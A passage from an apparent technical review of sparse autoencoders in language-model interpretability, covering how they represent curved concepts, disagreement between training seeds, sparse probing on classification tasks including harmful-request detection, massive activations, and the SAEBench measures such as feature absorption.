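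If an SAE tiles a shape heavily, many of its latents should also have nearly identical decoder directions. Neighbours among 24 directions evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, at most about 100 latents had a neighbour that close. In the one SAE where they looked further, all of those neighbours were dead.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

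Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define what it would mean for an SAE to represent a shape well. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few shapes, each lying in a subspace with a small number of dimensions, k. For a circle, k is 2. An SAE captures a shape if there is one fixed group of at most k latents for which

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

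for every point x on the shape. The sum covers only the latents in the group, with activation values fᵢ and decoder directions dᵢ, and ε is the permitted error. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a shape:

| Regime | Latents used for the shape | How they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About k | The same group fires at every point |
| Shattering | Many more than k | Each fires on its own patch, and they rarely fire together |
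| Dilution | Many more than k | Several redundant latents fire at each point, in overlapping groups |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. The circle with 24 latents that fire one at a time is an example of shattering. All three regimes can reconstruct the activations accurately, so explained variance does not distinguish between them.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an SAE will capture a shape if it reconstructs the shape well, k of its decoder directions span the right subspace, and no two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more in absolute value. For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3. Real SAEs often break this limit because splitting produces latents with similar directions. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best sparse combination, which a trained encoder may not find.

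### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues created artificial activations in 128 dimensions to measure capture where the right answer is known. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and helices, with six variants of each. Every activation was the sum of points from four of these 48 shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to fire at once.

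Their main measure, restricted R-squared, tests how much of a shape a few latents can reconstruct:

1. Take the activations in which the shape is present, and record its true contribution to each.
2. Choose the decoder direction that explains most of the variation in those contributions, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
3. Set all other latents to zero and reconstruct the shape's contribution from the n that remain.
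4. Compute 1 − (squared error / variation in the true contributions).

A score near 1 when n equals the shape's number of dimensions indicates that the SAE captures the shape compactly. But a good solution can also score low. In the four-latent circle, the procedure might choose (1, 0) and (0, 1). These directions span the plane, but without negative activations they reconstruct only the positive part of each coordinate, so the score is 0.5. The second step doesn't favour adding the two opposite directions next, because no variation is left to explain. SAEs that use opposite pairs could therefore look more diluted than they are.

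Of the tested settings, the average score was highest when about four latents could fire at once. With fewer, the SAEs split shapes across unrelated groups of latents, and with more, redundant latents fired for the same points. However, the shapes occupy about 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about 10 active latents. The best-scoring SAEs are therefore unlikely to have captured the shapes fully.

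### Curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then looked for curved concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that varied mainly in one respect, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. PCA plots of the activations showed a line for temperature, a circle for days, a helix for years and a curved surface for colours. When they moved activations gradually from one value to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Along the temperature line, for instance, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning".

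They trained SAEs of five designs with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. Restricted R-squared rose as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the shape's number of dimensions. They conclude that the SAEs dilute the shapes. Pairs of latents with opposite directions could account for some of the extra latents, but each latent also covered only part of a shape. In the case of calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in one particular digit, and so fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

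*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own study, gives an example from the temperature line. A latent described as "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and another for extreme heat fires at the other. A rater could reasonably call both latents clear without noticing that they belong to the same scale.

These results cover nine concepts, chosen because the researchers expected them to vary continuously. They are good evidence that curved representations exist and that SAEs fragment them, but not that most of what a model represents is curved.

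### Finding the group that covers a shape

If a shape is spread over many latents, someone has to find the group. Engels and colleagues relied on similar decoder directions, which works when a shape has many closely spaced latents. It can fail under compact capture, because the latents may be perpendicular, as in the four-latent circle. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together. They fitted an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism, which gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

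exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it does not, and the first sum covers every pair of latents. The value hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j after allowing for all the others. If two latents fire together only because both tend to fire with a third, their J should be about zero even though they are correlated.

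The sign of J also differs between the regimes, being mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The method groups latents by the absolute value of J, because latents that are never active together can also belong to one shape.

On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of how closely latents are related. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate them. The comparison used only nine latents, all chosen using labels.

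Bhalla and colleagues also ran the method on a whole SAE without labels. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider it a workaround, because latents that contribute to several shapes blur the groups.

A more direct approach is to build the groups into the network. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained SAE variants whose latents are grouped into blocks, with each block switching on or off as a unit. On artificial mixtures of shapes, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variation in a shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data fit the assumptions behind the blocks, so a good result was likely. Activations within a block can also be negative, so the block doesn't need pairs of opposite latents.

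### Latents that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

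SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, although the latent's closest match had a similarity of only 0.10.

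The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE and the measure. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs, and more when SAEs were narrower or trained for longer. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This does not directly contradict the 30%, which is the share of latents that pass a threshold, because 0.80 is an average similarity between matched latents.

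Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They also suggested that SAEs trained with different seeds might approximate the same nonlinear feature with different directions.

### Does geometry explain the disagreement?

Bhalla and colleagues take up this suggestion. If a concept lies on a curved shape, many sets of directions can cover it equally well, so autoencoders trained with different seeds may learn different but equally valid latents. They offer similar explanations for the weak effects of steering with single latents and for the difficulty of automated interpretability.

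This explanation is mathematically possible, but a simple circle would produce little disagreement under the 0.7 rule. If two SAEs each place four evenly spaced directions on the same circle, the sets can be misaligned by at most 45 degrees, so each decoder direction still has a similarity of at least 0.707 to its nearest counterpart. With more directions, the match is closer. In three dimensions, a direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so two equally good sets can fail to match. The explanation therefore works better for shapes with more dimensions or for latents that are less evenly spaced.

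Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs rather than different seeds. They found that individual latents aligned poorly while activations on points from a given shape aligned well. This fits their account, but they also note that any SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations. Activations on a shape should therefore align well even if the latents differed for some other reason.

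Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on GPT-2 using 96 seeds and recorded how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The decoder directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and they lay in largely the same subspace with every seed.

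In an artificial example, 20 of 100 features lay in a shared plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs found the plane. This shows that SAEs trained with different seeds can find the same subspace but different latents within it. The 20 features were separate directions rather than points on a curve, so the effect does not require a curved shape.

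In GPT-2, the subspace of the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of the model's 768, far more than any single circle or helix needs. These latents also responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, which are not obviously parts of a curved concept. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises from a shared subspace.

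Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with closer neighbours tended to be more stable in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had the closer neighbours about 82% of the time. This result fits the geometric explanation less well. They had expected latents with many close neighbours to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves room to rotate the directions.

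A dense tiling could produce this result by chance, since any direction in a crowded region is close to some latent. So Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fired on the same tokens. The typical correlation between their activations was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. The same latents therefore seem to recur across seeds in these regions, rather than each seed producing a shifted version of the same tiling. All the seeds used the same order of training data, which may have increased their agreement.

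A direct test would take a known shape, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, and check whether the latents that cover it are the ones that change between seeds. Until someone runs this test, we won't know how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from curved concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues also claim more about automated interpretability than the evidence supports. They write that latents inspected in isolation will either reveal no meaning or suggest a false one. In Goodfire's temperature example, a description such as "Cold weather and its effects" is accurate for the latent's part of the scale, though it leaves out the rest.

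## Text classification with latents

People have labelled large collections of texts for simple concepts, such as whether a film review is positive or a sentence is grammatical. Researchers can use these labels to test latents without asking anyone to interpret them. They train a probe to predict the label from a few latents, then measure how well it predicts the labels of new texts.

### How k-sparse probing works

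The usual method has five steps:

1. Run each text through the model and the SAE, and record one value for each latent. This is often its activation on the last token, since by then the model has read the whole text.
2. For each latent, subtract its average value over texts without the label from its average over texts with the label.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences, whether positive or negative.
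4. Fit a logistic regression to the values of these k latents.
5. Test the result on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The logistic regression turns the values z₁ to zₖ into a probability p that the text has the label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ + b

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. Suppose the task is to recognise texts about basketball, and there are three training texts of each kind:

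| Latent | Basketball texts | Other texts | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 3, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Full stops | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | −2 |
| Teams | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Weather | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0 |

With k = 2, the probe uses the latents for basketball and full stops. Suppose training gives them weights of 1.5 and −1, with an offset of −0.5. If they fire at 2 and 1 on a new text, s is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. But if they fire at 1 and 3 on a basketball text, s is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The probe gets this text wrong because punctuation happened to correlate with the label in the training texts, which is called a spurious correlation.

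The difference in means also depends on how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fired at 0.5 on every basketball text and never on any other text would separate the two groups perfectly, yet it would rank below the latent for full stops. Ranking latents by this difference is still common. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), for example, uses it to build SAE probes, which it compares with three other kinds of probe.

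Many studies report a probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text with the label than to a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. In the table, the latent for teams has an AUC of 0.78, because the basketball text has the higher value in six of the nine pairs and ties in two, with each tie counting as half.

Researchers use these probes to rank SAEs by how well their latents match known concepts, or to test whether probes on latents work better than ordinary probes on the model's activations.

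### Ranking SAEs by known concepts

In 2024, Gao and colleagues used probes to check whether their SAEs had latents for concepts that a good SAE should find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss among the latents. This loss is close to 0 for confident, correct predictions and 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%.

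The baseline used the same probes on single channels, the individual coordinates of the raw activation vector. The latents did better than the channels on both GPT-2 and GPT-4, and TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU ones. On GPT-4, scores improved throughout SAE training, although it never uses the labels. Letting more latents fire at once improved scores up to a point, then made them worse.

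Single channels are a weak baseline, as they were in the rating study by Marks and colleagues. They also offer fewer candidates, and the best of many candidates tends to score higher than the best of a few. GPT-2 has 768 channels, while an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. Gao and colleagues also caution that the score depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If a model represents sentiment as several narrow features, an SAE that found all of them could score worse than one with a single broad latent.

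Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs separate the meanings of a word. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For instance, "space" means the universe in a sentence about astronauts and a gap in one about someone's teeth. The researchers recorded which latent fired most strongly on the word in each sentence:

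| | Same top latent | Different top latent |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (556 pairs) | Correct | Wrong |
| Different meanings (556 pairs) | Wrong | Correct |

On GPT-2, accuracy improved as the SAEs widened to about 49,000 latents, then levelled off. Minegishi and colleagues ranked the designs by F1 score, counting a pair as positive if the meaning was the same. ReLU SAEs scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, the reverse of the order their reconstruction quality would suggest.

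This ranking is weak evidence, because an SAE that ignores meaning can get a higher F1 score than one that partly captures it. If the top latent depended only on the word and not the sentence, it would be the same in all 1,112 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score of 0.67. An SAE that got 60% of each kind of pair right would have an F1 score of only 0.60. The TopK SAEs also had 96 to 384 latents active on each token, compared with the 32 that Paulo and Belrose used, so the comparison may not apply to sparser SAEs.

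Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may not concern the word's meaning. They checked some cases by computing which output tokens the top latent promotes. For "space", these tokens included "shuttle" and "gravity" in the sentence about astronauts, and "layout" and "vacated" in the other. But for "ball" meaning a formal dance, the tokens included "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics". That latent seems to respond to the letters, like the "coff" latent that fired on "coffin".

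In a larger comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) probed eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, using 16 latents for each task. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Probing scores can also be noisy, so small differences between designs are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Latents against ordinary probes on 113 tasks

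In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents are better than existing methods. They expected SAEs to help most when labelled data is scarce or unreliable. If a few latents match the concept, a probe restricted to them has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, places in Manhattan, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. The activations came from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

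The alternatives were five standard methods, all applied to the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other methods using a "quiver of arrows" test, where the arrows are the available methods. The test simulates a researcher who tries every method, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and then uses it on the test data. It measures how much the AUC on the test data changes when SAE probes are added to the options.

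Giving a researcher another method to choose from can lower the test AUC, because the researcher chooses by validation AUC. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. If the SAE probe is available, the researcher picks it and gets a test AUC of 0.88 instead of 0.89.

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe won the validation stage on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that adding several SAE probes gives them more chances to win the validation stage by luck. But SAE probes also did worse on average than the baselines in direct comparisons, so the selection procedure does not explain the result.

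They then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples have the label | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels are flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts differ in kind from training texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

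The researchers did not use the quiver for the last two conditions because validation data with wrong labels, or from a different source, does not reliably predict test performance. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any condition, although in some settings they had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks. The results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B with a TopK SAE, though the researchers did not repeat the covariate shift condition there.

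Some of the 113 tasks are closely related, so their results are not independent evidence. Twenty-one concern two-word phrases, such as "credit card" and "blood pressure", and several others fall into groups on similar subjects, such as three boroughs of New York. Even so, the tasks cover enough different subjects to make a large general advantage for these SAEs unlikely.

Raising the SAE's L0 and k improved the probes, while changing its width made little difference. Probes therefore work better with less sparse SAEs, although sparsity is supposed to make latents easier to interpret. In an online post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers acknowledge that some future form of SAE may be useful even if current ones are not.

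### A latent that knows only English

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the cause of the poor results under covariate shift, which they tested on eight tasks. In three of these, the test texts were in a different language from the training texts. Other tasks changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Reading the latent's top English passages would not have revealed this.

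They also tested whether the probes relied on spurious latents. For three tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest differences in means and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. It did not help on the third task, recognising politicians. These gains are much smaller than the losses from covariate shift, so spurious latents are not the main cause of those losses.

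The descriptions were also an unreliable guide to which latents would carry over. For "living room", the language model ranked a latent for scientific experiments and laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, 0.65.

### Finding faults in datasets

The one advantage of an SAE probe over an ordinary probe is that people can read descriptions of the latents it uses. Kantamneni and colleagues used these descriptions to look for faults in the datasets. The dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's has a fault like the one in the basketball example. One latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

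A second case involved CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as grammatical or not. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including some labeled grammatical in CoLA, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority judgment differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers.

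The 25% figure is probably too high. The models also rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but correct English. The latent fired on this sentence too, so it may respond to unusual word order as well as to errors.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same faults in both cases using logistic regression. They ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most to punctuation. On CoLA, most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that logistic regression most confidently called ungrammatical were faulty too.

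On the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA's labels, the latent matched the models more often than logistic regression did. A probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors, which a single latent has little capacity to do. But both methods had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

Probing also revealed some bad descriptions. A latent described as firing on the names of researchers and scientific authors identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. The description is almost certainly wrong or incomplete, and a rater who trusted it would not have guessed this use.

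### One token or all of them

Some earlier studies had found an advantage for SAE probes. A 2024 study by Bricken and others at Anthropic used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. This can detect a concept that appears only in the middle of a text. The study also max-pooled the raw activations, which puts them at a disadvantage because the highest value of an arbitrary coordinate has no clear meaning.

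Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better baseline, an attention probe. It learns two directions, q and v, and gives a text the score

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + …

where xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1, and each is proportional to e^(xₜ·q). The direction q thus determines which tokens count, and v determines what they count towards.

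| SAE probe | Baselines | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from pooling therefore disappears when the baseline can also use every token. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so they depend on a small number of cases. The paper mentions 60 tasks, not 46.

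Gallifant and others (2025) also reported better results with SAEs than with baselines. They pooled latents over all tokens, but their neural baseline used only the last token. They also replaced each value with 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the threshold in their own experiment, it made the SAE probes worse. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing the studies' disagreement to pooling alone, since they also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

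### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar negative result on a task of practical importance. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, even disguised ones. They expected a probe on a few latents to handle unfamiliar disguises better than an ordinary probe, because an ordinary probe has more freedom to learn spurious patterns.

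They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capital letters.

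A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. No single latent fit even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Selecting latents with an L1 penalty instead of by difference in means gave similar results.

The team suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for chat because their training had not included the model's own replies. Further training on conversations improved the probes but closed only about half the gap.

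The SAEs lost some of the information needed for classification. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUC on new prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the training on conversations. A fall of 0.048 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about one time in 20, compared with less than one in 1,000 with the original activations. On familiar prompts, AUC fell by only about 0.002, so a test on those alone would have missed most of the loss. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) reports a smaller loss in a study of political tweets, where an SAE with 64 active latents kept most of the information about partisanship.

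Smith and colleagues considered several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. Or the SAEs may represent the spurious patterns just as well as the real ones, so sparsity would not protect against the spurious ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also could not have shown that SAEs were better, because the linear probe was already almost perfect.

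The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs because an SAE latent had helped the team fix the data used to train the linear probe. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions. The team noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the two groups of prompts well, and then corrected this and other formatting differences. Without these corrections, the linear probe would probably have learned the same differences and done worse on new prompts.

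The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for now. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have justified this. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the small number of clear successes. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and debugging datasets.

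### Massive activations

One known flaw in SAEs could have explained some of these results. In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values on a few tokens, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of ten models.

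This makes explained variance misleading. If the main direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

share unexplained elsewhere ≈ share unexplained in total / (1 − w)

When the main direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

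The flaw also makes some latents depend on the random seed. A TopK SAE can rebuild the main direction from many different sets of latents, and nothing in its training favours one set over another. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. When they removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the models where the top latents had been less stable than average.

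If the flaw had also caused the weak probing results, this correction should have improved them. Delisle and Tan tested this on four standard datasets: SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), AG News (topics of news stories), Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews) and Emotion (feelings expressed in tweets). They averaged each latent's activation over up to 64 tokens and fitted probes to the 20 latents most informative about the label. The table shows average accuracy over the four datasets for four of the eight models they probed.

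| Model | 20 latents, standard SAE | 20 latents, corrected SAE | 100 latents, standard SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8% | 80.1% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

The correction changed the average by less than one percentage point in every model. On single datasets the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1. Probes on the raw activations still performed much better than probes on 20 latents.

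The main direction carries little information about these labels, which explains why removing it made so little difference. A probe that used only this direction was right 38% to 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing if all classes were equally common. Probing is therefore a poor way to detect this flaw, since two SAEs can have nearly the same probing score even when the most important latents reappear with a new seed in only one of them.

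The choice of tokens mattered far more than the correction. With standard SAEs, using only the last token lowered the accuracy of the 20-latent probes by 8 to 18 points, depending on the model. This helps explain why studies that pool differently reach different conclusions about SAE probes.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the method has to act on a concept chosen in advance. The researchers think SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because an SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts to search.

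They also argue that we should expect SAEs to do worse than other methods at detection. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do. A smaller set of clearer inputs can still help when there is little training data, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested this and found no benefit on average.

The main evidence for the reply comes from hypothesis generation, in which researchers look for concepts that predict an outcome. Movva and others (2025) started with texts and a number for each, such as news headlines and the engagement each received. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selected the latents that best predicted the number, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests receive more engagement.

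They compared this method with asking a language model for hypotheses, topic models, counts of short phrases, and selecting embedding coordinates without an SAE. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. Unlike the 61 tasks of Gao and colleagues, this comparison includes methods that people might really use instead of an SAE. However, Peng and Movva are promoting a method they helped develop, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

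Hypothesis generation can also tolerate unreliable latents. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly, without the latent. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests would miss the other half in detection, but the new labels will include them. Labeling also catches wrong suggestions, but it cannot find a concept for which the SAE has no latent.

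Testing a long list of candidate concepts can produce false positives. If researchers test 1,000 concepts unrelated to the outcome, about 50 will appear significant at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to economics research, therefore combines its search for hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them.

A real correlation can also be uninformative. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lists hypotheses about speeches in the US Congress, including one about requests for unanimous consent, a routine part of Senate procedure. If the party in control makes most of these requests, they help to predict a speaker's party but are no guide to its views. Both the ordinary method and a version meant to adjust for other variables produced this hypothesis,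 so a person still has to judge which findings matter.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain every result. Nobody had told Kantamneni and colleagues to look for full stops in AI-written text, so finding them was the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind, yet logistic regression also revealed them. But the researchers found the fault with latents first, so they already knew what to look for when they tried logistic regression. Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with question marks. They thought they could plausibly have found such faults without an SAE given more time, but were not sure they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone. A fairer test would give one team an SAE and another only ordinary probes, and compare how many hidden faults each finds in the same datasets.

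## SAEBench and the audit of its scores

Most studies of SAEs use their own models, tasks and settings, so their results are hard to compare. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, applies the same eight measures to any SAE, and many researchers now use it to test new designs. In 2026 David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, examined the measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised researchers to stop using two of them.

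### Eight measures and seven designs

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal, a variant with a modified sparsity penalty. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so the data cannot explain differences in the scores.

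| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability score |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Disentanglement (keeping concepts separate) | RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), unlearning |

GPT-4o mini computes the automated score by the detection method, using 1,000 random latents with 14 passages each. The probing measure is the average accuracy on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography. The main results use a single latent for each task.

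### Feature absorption

Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose a model represents "short" as s + h, where s is the direction for "starts with S", h is a direction for the rest of the word's meaning, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An SAE with one latent for s and another for h reconstructs "short" using both, with activations that add up to 2. If the second latent has the direction (s + h)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41. The sparsity penalty falls and the reconstruction stays perfect, but the latent for "starts with S" no longer fires on "short". The latent for female names that did not fire on "Lily" had the same fault.

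To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues use the first letters of words. For each letter, they train a probe on the model's activations and treat its direction as the true one. They then find the main latent for the letter, adding others if they clearly improve classification, so that a letter split among several latents does not count as absorbed. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they compare how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along the probe's direction:

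absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

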